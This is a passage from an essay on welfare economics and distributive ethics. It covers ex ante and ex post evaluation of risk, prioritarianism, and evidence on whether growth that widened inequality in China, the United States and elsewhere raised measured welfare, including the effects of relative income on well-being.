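Kanbur later came to think that adding up poor people's gains and losses is not enough, because it also matters whether any of them loses. Suppose one reform gives a poor person 100 units and takes 30 from another equally poor person, while a second gives each of them 30. If both stay below the poverty line, the first reform reduces the total shortfall by 70 and the second by only 60, but Kanbur prefers the second because no poor person loses. On his view, a change that benefits everyone can be better than its effect on the poverty index suggests.

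The assumption that every gain raises the score is more open to question when the figures are incomes, because the Pareto principle then implies it only if nobody's well-being depends on what others have. Grün and Klasen note that one can derive Sen's function from preferences in which people care about the whole distribution of income, but that function still gives every gain a positive weight. If people mind being behind others more than those preferences imply, respecting the Pareto principle in well-being may require a function of incomes to fall after some changes that raise everyone's income.

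## What if everyone's prospects improve but some people will lose?

In the four-person example, every person is certain to gain. Many economic changes don't offer that certainty. When a country opens its markets to imports or an industry adopts new machinery, some people will end up worse off, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so everyone may have reason to expect a gain. Such a change raises everyone's expected well-being, which is the average of the levels a person might reach, weighted by their probabilities.

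Suppose everyone in a large population has a well-being of 4. A change gives each person an equal chance of 8 or 1, and half the population will end up at each level. Everyone's expected well-being rises to 4.5. But a prioritarian might take the square root of the level each person actually reaches. The average of these square roots falls from 2 to about 1.91, so the change is for the worse when judged by its outcome.

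Economists call an evaluation ex ante if it is based on people's prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post if it is based on how they end up. The ex ante Pareto principle favours any change that raises everyone's expected well-being. It differs from the principle in earlier sections, which concerned gains that people actually receive.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) gives a medical example. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms of testing modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. The recommendation gave every woman slightly better prospects, but it also meant more early deaths from undiagnosed cancer.

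### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that two attractive assumptions rule out giving priority to the worst off. The first is that society should reason by expected utility, which means it should score every possible outcome and rank risky options by their expected score. The second is the ex ante Pareto principle. Together they imply that the score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, where the weight on each person's utility does not depend on how badly off they are.

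To see why, compare giving Ann and Bob 4.5 each for certain with a coin toss that gives one of them 8 and the other 1. Each person's expected level is 4.5 either way, so the two options are equally good if we judge by prospects. The expected score of the toss is the average of the scores for (8, 1) and (1, 8). An impartial ranking gives those two outcomes the same score, so (8, 1) must score the same as (4.5, 4.5). The same reasoning works for any two numbers, so only the total matters.

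Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the first assumption. Suppose a prize would put either Ann or Bob at 4 and leave the other at 0. We can give it to Ann or toss a coin. The expected total is 4 either way, so the options rank equally under Harsanyi's sum, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

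The objection also applies to prioritarians who look only at final levels, since one person ends at 4 and the other at 0 whichever method we use. The philosopher John Broome answers by describing outcomes more fully, so that being at 0 after losing a fair toss is different from being at 0 without ever having had a chance. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, work on including such considerations in the evaluation of outcomes. If fair chances matter in themselves, the 8-or-1 change is less bad than one whose losers are fixed in advance.

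### Judging prospects or judging outcomes

Someone who cares about distribution has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. One option is to keep the ex ante Pareto principle and take the square root of each person's expected level. The score in the example then rises from 2 to 2.12, so the change counts as an improvement. But once we learn who the losers are, each person's expected level is either 8 or 1, and the same method gives 1.91. The change therefore counts as an improvement at first, even though we already know it will count as a worsening once the losers are identified.

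In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the economist Marc Fleurbaey illustrates the problem with two hypothetical outcomes of climate change. In one, the far north and south gain while the tropics suffer, and in the other, the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution is much worse than it would have been without climate change. Yet if nobody's expected well-being falls, a method based only on people's prospects counts the change as harmless.

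The other option is to judge outcomes and give up the ex ante Pareto principle. The simplest way is to take the expected value of the average square root. This also has a drawback when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose the whole population will end at either 8 or 1, with equal probability. The expected score is still 1.91, so the method rules out the gamble, even though it improves everyone's prospects and cannot create inequality.

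Fleurbaey's solution is to calculate the equally-distributed equivalent of each possible outcome, as Atkinson did for incomes, and then take the expected value of these equivalents. If half the people end at 8 and half at 1, the equivalent is 1.91 squared, or 3.66, which is below 4. If everyone shares the same fate, the equivalent is either 8 or 1, and the expected value is 4.5.

| Method | No change | Half at 8, half at 1 | All at 8 or all at 1 |
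|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average well-being | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Square root of expected well-being | 2 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Expected average of square roots | 2 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Expected equivalent level | 4 | 3.66 | 4.5 |

Fleurbaey proves that a continuous ranking must take the last form if it meets three conditions. It never ranks an option whose result is certain to be worse above the alternative. When people are certain to end up equally well off, it ranks an option higher if everyone's expected well-being is higher. When there is no risk, it ranks an option higher if everyone is better off.

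The drawback is that the verdict on a choice can depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose Ann is at 4 and can take the 8-or-1 gamble, while Bob's level is fixed. If Bob is at 4, the gamble raises the expected equivalent level of the pair from 4 to 4.04. If Bob is at 16, the gamble lowers it from 9 to 8.95. Bob might even be long dead, and then it seems strange that his level should matter.

Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general. He replies that it isn't odd to worry about risks that could leave future generations worse off than their ancestors. If scores weight people by rank, as Sen's function does, past generations make no difference as long as later ones would be better off than them even with bad luck. That makes the result easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why the evaluation of Ann's gamble should depend on Bob.

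### Would we choose the same with full information?

Fleurbaey's main argument for judging outcomes is that people's agreement beforehand may rest on ignorance. If an adviser shared our values and knew exactly what would happen, we should follow the adviser's recommendation. Sometimes we can work out what the adviser would recommend without being told, because it would be the same whatever happens.

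He and Voorhoeve develop this with a case about two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She can give both children one of two medicines. The first leaves each of them considerably impaired, at a well-being of 0.8. The second preserves one child's full sight, at 1, and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child has an equal chance of either outcome. Each child's expected well-being with the second medicine is 0.825, so a guardian thinking only of Adam or only of Bill would choose it.

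Suppose Teresa gives enough priority to the worse off that she would choose the first medicine for Bill's sake if she knew Bill would do badly, and for Adam's sake if she knew Adam would. (This takes more priority than the square root gives, since the square roots average 0.894 for the first medicine and 0.903 for the second.) She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that rationality requires her to choose it now. The guardians' agreement matters little, because one of them would withdraw it on learning the facts.

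The 8-or-1 change has the same structure. Whichever people lose, half will be at 8 and half at 1, and a prioritarian who uses the square root would reject that result if they knew who would lose. But the argument doesn't apply when everyone gets the same outcome or only one person is affected. With full information, we would then accept the gamble if it were going to turn out well and reject it if not, so we can't tell in advance what we would choose.

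The argument also gives a utilitarian no reason to change their mind, since a utilitarian would choose the second medicine even knowing that Bill would do badly. It is aimed at people who would protect the worst off if they could identify them. These people need some reason to protect the worst off less when they can't identify them, and not knowing who they are is a poor reason by itself.

Mongin (2017) makes a related criticism of agreement without shared reasons, which he calls "spurious unanimity". For example, two people may both welcome a bet because each is sure of winning, but their agreement is no evidence that the bet is good for both. Fleurbaey's objection also applies when everyone agrees about the probabilities.

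In the mammogram case, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent shouldn't recommend a test whose expected harms to her outweigh its expected benefits. But they think public officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly. Suppose officials could take money from services that bring each woman a modest benefit and spend it on reducing false positives, so that screening was no longer a net burden. Even if this left every woman with slightly worse prospects than she would have with no screening, it might be the better policy because it would prevent many early deaths.

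### The case for respecting prospects

One reply is that adults who understand the odds are entitled to take their chances. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that deferring to poorly informed preferences may not promote autonomy. They add that Teresa would not be overriding anyone's right to choose, because the medicine is hers. This second point is less convincing for economic policy, since a government doesn't own the economy as Teresa owns her medicine, and citizens can say that the choice is theirs.

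Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argue against prioritarianism in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In their example, a woman has an equal chance of developing a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the day, or a slight one, which would limit how far she could walk. She can take only one of two treatments, and must take it before she knows which impairment she will develop. One would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe, and the other would cure the slight one. She is indifferent between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger considering her in isolation could reasonably be indifferent too, but a prioritarian must favour the treatment for the very severe impairment, sometimes even if the woman herself would prefer the other.

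They then imagine a group in which half the people will develop each impairment, and agree with prioritarians that the stranger should treat the very severe one. They think the cases differ because a single person who runs the risk also has a chance of the larger benefit, whereas in the group one person's benefit does nothing for another. The objection is that prioritarians overlook this moral difference between one life and several, because they give the benefits the same weights in both cases.

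Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, doesn't share the intuition about the single patient. He finds it natural to save her from the worse fate even if that somewhat lowers her expected well-being. Parfit asks why adding a second person should matter. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80, and we can either raise him to 20 if he is at 10 or raise him to 91 if he is at 80. Now add Ted, who faces the same possibilities but has the opposite luck. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would help whoever is at 10 when Ted is included, but would not necessarily choose to help Tom at 10 when he is alone, even though his own prospects are the same in both cases.

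Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, replies that we can justifiably rely on expected well-being when we have nothing else to go on, but that we should overcome our ignorance when we can. We can do so in the case of Tom and Ted, because one of them is certain to be at 10. Otsuka therefore agrees with the full-information argument in cases like the 8-or-1 change. His and Voorhoeve's objection is a reason not to apply prioritarianism to a single person's risks, but it doesn't justify the ex ante Pareto principle when one person's loss accompanies another's gain.

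Prospects may still matter to whether a change can be justified to each person. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, compare two cases in which Albert and Bob both start at 0.8. In the first, Albert has an equal chance of rising to 1 or falling slightly, and Bob is unaffected. In the second, there is an equal chance that Bob will rise to 1 or that Albert will fall slightly. The possible final distributions are the same apart from the names, so someone who looks only at outcomes has to judge the cases alike. But the second is harder to justify to Albert, who might lose and can't gain. The 8-or-1 change is more like the first case, since everyone who risks falling to 1 also has a chance of 8. This counts in its favour, even if it isn't enough to justify the losses.

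Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, argues that prioritarianism can recommend acts that increase inequality, lower total well-being and worsen everyone's prospects. A similar case arises if we replace the gamble in which everyone ends at 8 or everyone ends at 1 with a policy that puts half the people at 3 and half at 5, chosen at random. Expected well-being falls from 4.5 to 4 for everyone, and the policy creates inequality where there would have been none. But the expected average of square roots rises from 1.91 to 1.98, so the prioritarian has to prefer the policy. This is a strong objection to that way of scoring risk. Fleurbaey's method avoids it here, since the expected equivalent level falls from 4.5 to 3.94.

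It also matters what the numbers measure. Many economists define utility by people's preferences between gambles, so saying that 8-or-1 has a higher expected utility than a certain 4 just means that a well-informed person would choose the gamble in their own interest. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) argues that the intuition that the worse off should have priority does not support a prioritarianism stated in terms of such utilities. If she is right, prioritarians need some other argument for taking square roots of them.

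Whether everyone's prospects improve depends on how we pick people out. Adam and Bill each have an even chance of full sight, but "the child who will do worse" is certain to end at 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual statement of the principle is incomplete for this kind of reason. One way of completing it, the paper finds, makes it equivalent to a version of utilitarianism, and the paper defends a more demanding reading instead. If that reading requires an option to be better for people however we pick them out, the 8-or-1 change fails it, because the change is worse for the people who will lose.

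### When nobody will lose

The conflict between prospects and outcomes doesn't arise when everyone is certain to gain. Someone with full information about such a change would still find no losers, so prioritarians have to favour it. Strong egalitarians may still reject the four-person change, but for reasons unrelated to risk.

Uncertainty about who will gain most makes no difference either. Suppose nobody knows whose land the oil is under, but each of the four people will gain at least one unit of well-being wherever it is. All four methods in the table then favour the change, because every possible result leaves everyone better off.

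Compensation can sometimes turn a gamble into a change in which nobody loses. If taxes and payments after the 8-or-1 change left the winners at 4.8 and the losers at 4.1, nobody would have lost, and the average of the square roots would be 2.11 instead of 1.91. But if the change merely passes the Kaldor–Hicks test and the winners never actually pay, half the population is still at 1.

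## Has growth that widened gaps raised measured welfare?

Atkinson's and Sen's functions rise whenever everyone gains. In actual growth, some incomes usually fall while most rise, so whether the score goes up depends on how large the gains are compared with the losses and the wider gaps. Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay (2014), in *Growth, Inequality, and Social Welfare*, used household surveys from around the world to find out whether measured welfare rose.

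Their data on developing countries come from a World Bank collection of surveys, and those on richer countries from the Luxembourg Income Study. They compared surveys of the same country at least five years apart, and call the period between them a spell. Both surveys in a spell had to be of the same type, because consumption surveys aren't comparable with income surveys.

They split the growth in welfare over each spell into two parts. The first is how fast welfare would have grown if every income had grown at the same rate. The second is the gain or loss from the change in distribution, in percentage points of growth. For Sen's function, these are the growth rate of the mean and the growth rate of 1 minus the Gini. If the change in the four-person example took ten years, the mean grew by 6.9 per cent a year, 1 minus the Gini shrank by 2.8 per cent a year, and Sen's score grew by the difference,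 4.1 per cent a year.

The same method works for the average income of the poorest 40 per cent, which the World Bank was then using to measure what it calls shared prosperity. In China between 1990 and 2007, mean income grew by 6.7 per cent a year. The share of income going to the poorest 40 per cent shrank by 1.7 per cent a year, so their average income grew by 5.0 per cent a year. Over the 17 years, mean income roughly tripled, while the average for the poorest 40 per cent rose to about 2.3 times its starting level. If their share had stayed constant and total income had grown just as much, their average income in 2007 would have been about a third higher.

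### How much depends on growth?

Dollar and colleagues asked how much of the variation in welfare growth across all the spells came from variation in mean income growth.

| Welfare function | Extra welfare growth per extra point of mean growth | Share of variance due to mean growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sen's function | 1.00 | 92% |
| Atkinson's, parameter 1 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Atkinson's, parameter 2 | 1.04 | 69% |
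| Atkinson's, parameter 3 | 1.08 | 53% |
| Income of the poorest 40% | 1.02 | 77% |
| Income of the poorest 10% | 1.15 | 41% |

The figures in the middle column are all close to 1 or a little above it. If fast growth usually widened relative gaps, they would be below 1, because rising inequality would offset part of each extra point of growth. On average, then, the poor did not fall further behind in spells of fast growth than in spells of slow growth.

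The last column shows how much of the variance in welfare growth is explained by differences in mean growth, which doesn't tell us how large the losses from inequality were. If rising inequality had taken exactly three points off welfare growth in every spell, differences in mean growth would explain 100 per cent of the variance, even though the losses would be large everywhere. The 92 per cent is therefore reassuring only alongside a separate finding that the losses were small. Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay (2015) report in the published version, *Growth, inequality and social welfare*, that changes in inequality were small on average and that a little extra growth would make up for a typical increase.

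That average includes countries where gaps narrowed. Brazil's Gini fell from 0.60 to 0.55 during the 2000s, while China's rose from 0.32 to 0.42 in about twenty years and that of the United States rose from 0.30 to 0.40 in about forty. China and the United States are therefore more relevant than the average country to the question of whether growth that widens gaps raises welfare.

Growth in mean income accounts for less of the variance in welfare growth when the welfare function concentrates on the poorest. Dollar and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling error. A survey reaches few households in the poorest tenth, so their measured share of income can jump between surveys even if their true share hasn't changed. But some of the pattern must be real, because a small group's income depends more on how growth is distributed than a whole population's does.

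People who don't accept any of the functions in the table can use generalised Lorenz curves instead. In 75 per cent of spells, every increasing, concave welfare function moved in the same direction as the mean. (Some of these were spells in which the mean fell and so did everything else.)

In the other 25 per cent, the functions disagree. Suppose four people's incomes change from (10, 20, 30, 40) to (9, 24, 45, 120). The mean almost doubles, but the poorest person loses a unit. Atkinson's score rises if its inequality-aversion parameter is 2 and falls if it is 3, so whether welfare has risen depends on how averse to inequality we are. All these functions rise when everyone gains, so if the mean rose during a spell but some function fell, not everyone's income rose, unless survey errors produced the disagreement. But all the functions can also rise when some people have lost, as long as those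 losses don't reduce the total going to any poorest fraction of the population.

### Who gained in China and the United States?

*Capital Accumulation, Private Property and Rising Inequality in China, 1978-2015* (Piketty, Yang and Zucman, 2017) combines surveys with tax records and national accounts to estimate how much each income group gained. It compares China with the United States and France, using pre-tax income adjusted for inflation.

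| Growth in average income, 1978–2015 | China | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 811% | 59% | 39% |
| Poorer half | 401% | −1% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 768% | 42% | 35% |
| Top 10% | 1,289% | 115% | 44% |
| Top 1% | 1,897% | 198% | 67% |

In China every group gained. The poorer half's share of income fell from 27 to 15 per cent, but mean income rose ninefold, so the poorer half's average income rose fivefold. In the four-person example, the share of the two poorest people falls by a similar proportion, from 30 to 17.5 per cent, but the mean only doubles, so their combined consumption rises by just 17 per cent. Most of China's rise in inequality took place before 2006. Inequality seems to have levelled off since, although Piketty and colleagues had no national data on high-income taxpayers after 2011.

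The income share of the poorer half fell proportionally less in the United States than in China, by about 38 per cent compared with 45 per cent. But the American mean income would have had to grow by about 61 per cent to keep the poorer half's income from falling, and it grew by 59 per cent. On these figures, American growth did not benefit everyone, so someone who accepts the Pareto principle can still object that it did nothing for half the population.

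Whether this growth raised measured welfare depends on the welfare function. If, as a rough approximation, incomes grew at the same rate for everyone within each of three groups (the poorer half, the next 40 per cent and the top tenth), Atkinson's score with a parameter of 1 rose by about 24 per cent in the United States, less than half as much as the mean, and almost sevenfold in China. A function based only on the poorer half's incomes would show a fivefold rise in China and no gain in the United States.

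The figures are for income before tax, so they leave out much of what the American government did to raise the incomes of the poorer half. They also compare ranks rather than people. The poorer half of adults in 2015 were mostly different people from the poorer half in 1978, and individuals change places even over short periods. If the person with 10 in the four-person example rises to 24 and the person with 20 falls to 11, the distribution is still (11, 24, 45, 120), but someone has lost 9 units. Similarly, a worker whose factory closed could have lost a great deal while average income rose at every rank.

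So the Chinese figures don't prove that growth was a Pareto improvement in income, although they show that the poorer half as a group gained enormously. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2023) point out in *A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality* that growth at the lowest ranks understates the gains of people who began there, because some of them moved up.

### Do surveys miss the rich?

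Very rich people are hard to reach in surveys and often under-report what they earn. According to surveys, China's top 1 per cent received 6.5 per cent of income in 2015, while Piketty and colleagues estimate about 14 per cent and regard that as a lower bound. Estimates for the very top are also uncertain. In the working paper, the average income of the richest 0.001 per cent in China rose almost fortyfold. Stanford SCCEI's *The Rise of Wealth, Private Property, and Income Inequality in China*, a summary of the version published in 2019, reports a rise of just over 26-fold. In both versions, the poorer half's income rose fivefold.

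If surveys miss growth at the top, they understate both the rise in inequality and growth in the mean. For the income of the poorest 40 per cent, the two errors cancel exactly. Suppose China's mean income grew by 7.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2007, instead of the 6.7 per cent measured. The income of the poorest 40 per cent would still have grown by 5.0 per cent a year, so the loss from inequality would have been 2.7 percentage points instead of 1.7. The errors almost cancel under Sen's function as well, because it gives hardly any weight to the very top. The objection therefore casts doubt on whether changes in inequality were small, but not on whether measured welfare rose.

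Dollar and colleagues applied their method to estimates of top incomes based on tax data, and again found that growth in mean income explained most of the variation in welfare growth. For the United States they used Atkinson's function with parameters of 0.25 and 0.5, at the low end of the range economists usually consider, so this check does not show that the result holds under strong aversion to inequality.

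### Do the weights hide the damage?

The table of variance shares shows how much the results depend on the choice of function. The poorest 40 per cent is a crude cut-off. A function based only on this group's average income ignores everyone above the cut-off and, within the group, gives more weight to the same percentage raise when it goes to someone with a higher income. If two people in the group have incomes of 10 and 20, a 10 per cent raise for the second adds twice as much to the average as a 10 per cent raise for the first. Kraay and colleagues note that 39 per cent of the people in the poorest 40 per cent of the world are above the cut-off in their own countries, so national figures for the bottom 40 per cent leave them out.

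Others may object that these methods ignore absolute gaps. Figures from Piketty and colleagues imply that the gap in average annual income between China's top tenth and its poorer half grew from about 14,000 yuan in 1978 to about 222,000 in 2015, in 2015 prices. If every income had grown ninefold, this gap would have grown ninefold too, but Dollar and colleagues would have recorded no change in equality.

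Sen's function takes account of absolute gaps, and someone who thinks it gives them too little weight can multiply the Gini by a number k above 1, as in the variants discussed earlier. If China's mean income tripled while its Gini rose from 0.32 to 0.42, the score falls only if k is above about 2.1, so Chinese growth counts as an improvement even with k at 2. The threshold is 1.61 in the four-person example, where the mean only doubles.

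Darcillon and Azizi (2015) challenge Dollar and colleagues more directly, in a paper also titled *Growth, Inequality, and Social Welfare*. They think the earlier study gives too much weight to incomes at the top, so they attach the weights to incomes instead of individuals and focus on the rising share of top earners. Using data on 22 rich countries from 1980 to 2010, they estimate a threshold level of inequality. Below it, growth in mean income contributes more to welfare growth than changes in inequality do, as Dollar and colleagues found, but above it changes in inequality contribute more.

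The two studies can both be right, because rich countries grow slowly. A loss of one percentage point a year to inequality is a small part of China's 6.7 per cent growth but most of the 1.3 per cent a year by which American mean income grew between 1978 and 2015. Dollar and colleagues pooled rich countries with developing ones, where growth rates differ much more, so growth necessarily explained more of the variation in their sample.

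If rising inequality in a country above the threshold reduced welfare more than growth raised it, then welfare fell while mean income rose. Unless the welfare function penalises gains at the top, that can happen only if somebody's income fell. Darcillon and Azizi therefore give a good reason not to apply the average result to very unequal rich countries, but they don't show that a gain for everyone made any of those countries worse off.

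### The prosperity gap up to 2026

The World Bank now tracks shared prosperity with the prosperity gap, which Kraay and colleagues proposed and which avoids the faults of the 40 per cent cut-off. It is the average factor by which people's incomes must be multiplied to reach a fixed standard, which was $25 a day in their paper and is now $28. Someone with $14 a day needs twice as much to reach $28, and someone with $7 needs four times as much, so the gap for the two of them is 3.

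A smaller gap is better. The measure equals the standard divided by the harmonic mean of incomes, so it ranks distributions the same way as Atkinson's function with a parameter of 2. With a standard of 28, the gap in the four-person example falls from 1.46 to 1.14. The poorest person's gain of one unit accounts for 20 per cent of the improvement, and the richest person's gain of 80 units accounts for 37 per cent.

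With the $25 standard, the world's prosperity gap fell from 10.8 in 1990 to 5.0 in 2019, an improvement of 2.7 per cent a year. Growth in mean income contributed 1.5 percentage points and falling inequality contributed 1.2. Across the world as a whole, relative gaps therefore narrowed as incomes grew. Poor countries were catching up with rich ones, while inequality within countries, measured in the same way, rose slightly.

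The World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* puts the gap, by the newer standard, at almost 13 in 1981 and 4.5 in 2026. The largest regional improvement was in East Asia and the Pacific, which includes China, where *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone* (Lønborg and Yonzan, 2026) reports that the gap fell from 21 in 1981 to 2.5. In Sub-Saharan Africa, incomes would still have to rise at least elevenfold on average.

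According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the gap halved between 1990 and 2013 but has narrowed by barely 1 per cent a year since. About 811 million people live on less than $3 a day, the same share of the world's population as in 2019. Among the 169 economies with data, the number with a Gini above 0.40 fell from 72 in 1995 to 43 in 2024. Lønborg and Yonzan warn against treating such a fall as progress in itself, since a country's Gini can fall when the rich lose proportionally more than the poor, as happened in some places during the COVID-19 pandemic.

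The prosperity gap sometimes ranks a richer country below a poorer one. In 2019 mean income was about $84 a day in the United States and $59 in France, but Kraay and colleagues find a prosperity gap of 0.93 in the United States and 0.58 in France. Colombia has a higher mean income than Peru but also a larger prosperity gap.

The American result is fragile, however. Some people report no income in surveys because they are living on savings, and the measure can't divide by zero, so Kraay and colleagues treat everyone below $0.50 a day as having $0.50. With a standard of $25, each of these people counts as 50. If the proportion reporting no income were 0.7 percentage points higher in the United States than in France, that alone would account for the difference between the two countries. The proportion of people below $25 a day was similar, at 11 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent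 in France. Kraay and colleagues acknowledge that very low reported incomes need more careful treatment.

### Could the gains have gone further?

Growth can raise welfare even when the inequality that comes with it does harm. In China between 1990 and 2007, the income of the poorest 40 per cent grew by 5.0 per cent a year, even though a fall in their share of total income held that rate down by 1.7 percentage points. The 1.7 points cover only lost income, not any effect of inequality on politics or on life satisfaction, which did not simply follow income during China's boom.

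The comparison is also only with equally fast growth at constant shares, which may not have been possible. Dollar and colleagues looked for what accompanies growth and changes in inequality by running more than 8,000 regressions, covering every combination of 13 national characteristics. Countries where farming made up more of the economy tended to grow more slowly and become more equal, with a much larger effect on growth. A country that moves out of farming as quickly as China did may therefore have to accept some widening of gaps. But the researchers found little evidence that initial equality affected later growth, and few characteristics that reliably predicted changes in inequality.

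They conclude that there is no simple recipe for greater equality. They also conclude that some policies probably promote both equality and growth, since the two are uncorrelated. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the correlation, which would also be zero if the policies that affect inequality had no effect on growth.

The United Nations Development Programme's *Poverty-to-Prosperity Transitions* (2025) uses simulations for 126 developing countries to estimate that growth led by better distribution could lift 411 million people above a minimum level of prosperity set for each country's circumstances. Whether governments could achieve such a distribution without slowing growth is a separate question, and any simulated answer depends on assumptions about how people respond to taxes and other policies.

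A better distribution seems more plausible for the United States, because the poorer half gained so little from the actual one. If they had kept their share of income, and this had halved the country's growth, their average income before tax would have risen by about 30 per cent instead of falling by 1 per cent. In France, average income grew by only 39 per cent, but the poorer half's income grew by the same percentage. France differs from the United States in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that American policy could have achieved the same. But anyone who claims that the poorer half of Americans could not have done better has to explain why keeping their share constant would have eliminated almost all the country's growth.

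## Can people consume more and still be worse off?

The average income of the poorer half of Chinese adults rose about fivefold between 1978 and 2015, but surveys found that life satisfaction fell among people with low incomes for part of that period. A higher income buys more goods, but how much those goods improve someone's life may depend on what other people have. People compare themselves with others and can feel worse when they fall behind. They also compete for things that are hard to supply more of as the economy grows, such as homes close to good jobs.

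If either effect is strong enough, the poorest person in the four-person example is worse off at 11 than at 10, and the Pareto principle no longer supports the change.

### How strong would comparison have to be?

A simple model subtracts the effect of comparison from each person's well-being:

well-being = ln(own consumption) − g × ln(mean consumption)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes equal percentage rises in consumption worth equal amounts. The number g measures how much a person suffers when mean consumption rises. When g is 0, other people's consumption makes no difference. When g is 1, only the ratio of a person's consumption to the mean matters, so doubling everyone's consumption would make nobody better off.

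In the example, mean consumption doubles, which lowers everyone's well-being by g × ln 2, or about 0.69g. The poorest person's own extra consumption raises their well-being by ln(11 ÷ 10), or about 0.095, so they lose overall if g is more than about 0.14. The second-poorest person loses if g is more than 0.26, and the third-poorest if it is more than 0.58.

| Change in well-being | g = 0 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
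|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest (10 to 11) | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.25 | −0.60 |
| Second (20 to 24) | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.51 |
| Third (30 to 45) | +0.41 | +0.27 | +0.06 | −0.29 |
| Richest (40 to 120) | +1.10 | +0.96 | +0.75 | +0.41 |

If g is more than about 0.64, the sum of the four people's well-being falls, so even a utilitarian would call the change worse.

### Goods that growth can't multiply

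People can also end up worse off without minding what others have. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch wrote about positional goods, whose value to a buyer depends on what other people have or can pay. Housing is a familiar example. Suppose two flats are within walking distance of the best jobs, and each of the four people would spend up to half of their consumption to live in one. At the start, the two richest can bid up to 15 and 20, and the next can bid only 10, so the two richest get the flats for a little over 10 each.

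After the change, the richest person can spend 60 and wants both flats. The third person can bid no more than 22.5, so the richest takes both for a little over 45, and the third has to commute. The third person now has 45 units to spend on everything else, including a flat further out, up from about 20. That may well make up for the commute, but the rise from 30 to 45 overstates the improvement.

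The poorest person is less able to absorb such a loss. Suppose a selective school has a fixed number of places and admits the children with the highest marks. Once richer parents hire tutors, the poorest parent has to hire one too, to keep their child's chances the same. If this parent's consumption rises from 10 units to 11 but the tutor costs 2, only 9 are left for everything else, down from 10, so the parent is worse off even if they compare nothing with other families except exam results.

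Adjusting incomes for inflation doesn't fully solve the problem. A price index can capture higher rents, but because it uses average spending, it may understate how much a particular household's costs have risen. Inflation-adjusted figures also count the tutoring as extra consumption, even though the family bought the lessons only to avoid falling behind.

### What happens when other people get richer?

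Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) is the best-known attempt to measure how other people's earnings affect happiness. Luttmer used a survey that interviewed about 10,000 Americans in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and matched them with earnings in their local areas, which averaged about 150,000 inhabitants. Local events might affect both earnings and happiness, so he predicted each area's earnings from its mix of industries and occupations and from national pay.

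Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness by roughly as much as a similar fall in a person's own income, which corresponds to a g of about 1. With that g, everyone in the four-person example except the richest person would be worse off. If g were a fifth as large, the poorest person would still be worse off.

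Higher local earnings can also push up rents, which could account for part of this effect. But Luttmer found a larger effect among people who socialised more with their neighbours, which is easier to explain by people comparing themselves with their neighbours than by rents.

The result also depends on how we define a neighbour. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) combines American data on health and well-being with median incomes for postcode areas and metropolitan areas. It finds that well-being is higher among people whose close neighbours are richer, and lower among people whose wider region is richer. The paper distinguishes four ways that other people's incomes can affect well-being: public goods, the cost of living, expectations about one's own future income, and direct feelings about others' incomes, which may be altruistic. For instance, a rich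 neighbour might improve the local park, while a rich region mainly raises rents. So there may be no single g to put into the formula, and g could be negative for close neighbours.

In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up what a neighbour or colleague earned. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia (2020) found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that this widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent.

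This is strong evidence that comparison matters, because seeing a neighbour's tax record does not raise anyone's rent. But it doesn't give us a value for g, because the formula subtracts the same amount, g × ln(mean), from everyone's well-being in a society, so the gap between rich and poor is the same whatever g is. The Norwegian gap may have widened because poorer people felt worse, because richer people enjoyed learning that they were ahead, or both. Only the first would give the poorest of our four people a reason to regret the change.

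### Cash transfers in Kenya

Experiments in Kenya come closer to the four-person example because they changed people's wealth directly. The charity GiveDirectly gave cash to randomly chosen poor households in some villages, so chance determined how much richer a household's neighbours became. In *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015), Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro found that people's life satisfaction fell sharply when their neighbours became richer. The fall was largest among people who received nothing, and it more than offset the direct benefit of a transfer, as it would if g were above 1. They also found some evidence that the effect faded with time.

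However, households with richer neighbours also consumed somewhat less and held fewer assets. So some of these people had become materially worse off, whereas everyone in the four-person example consumes more.

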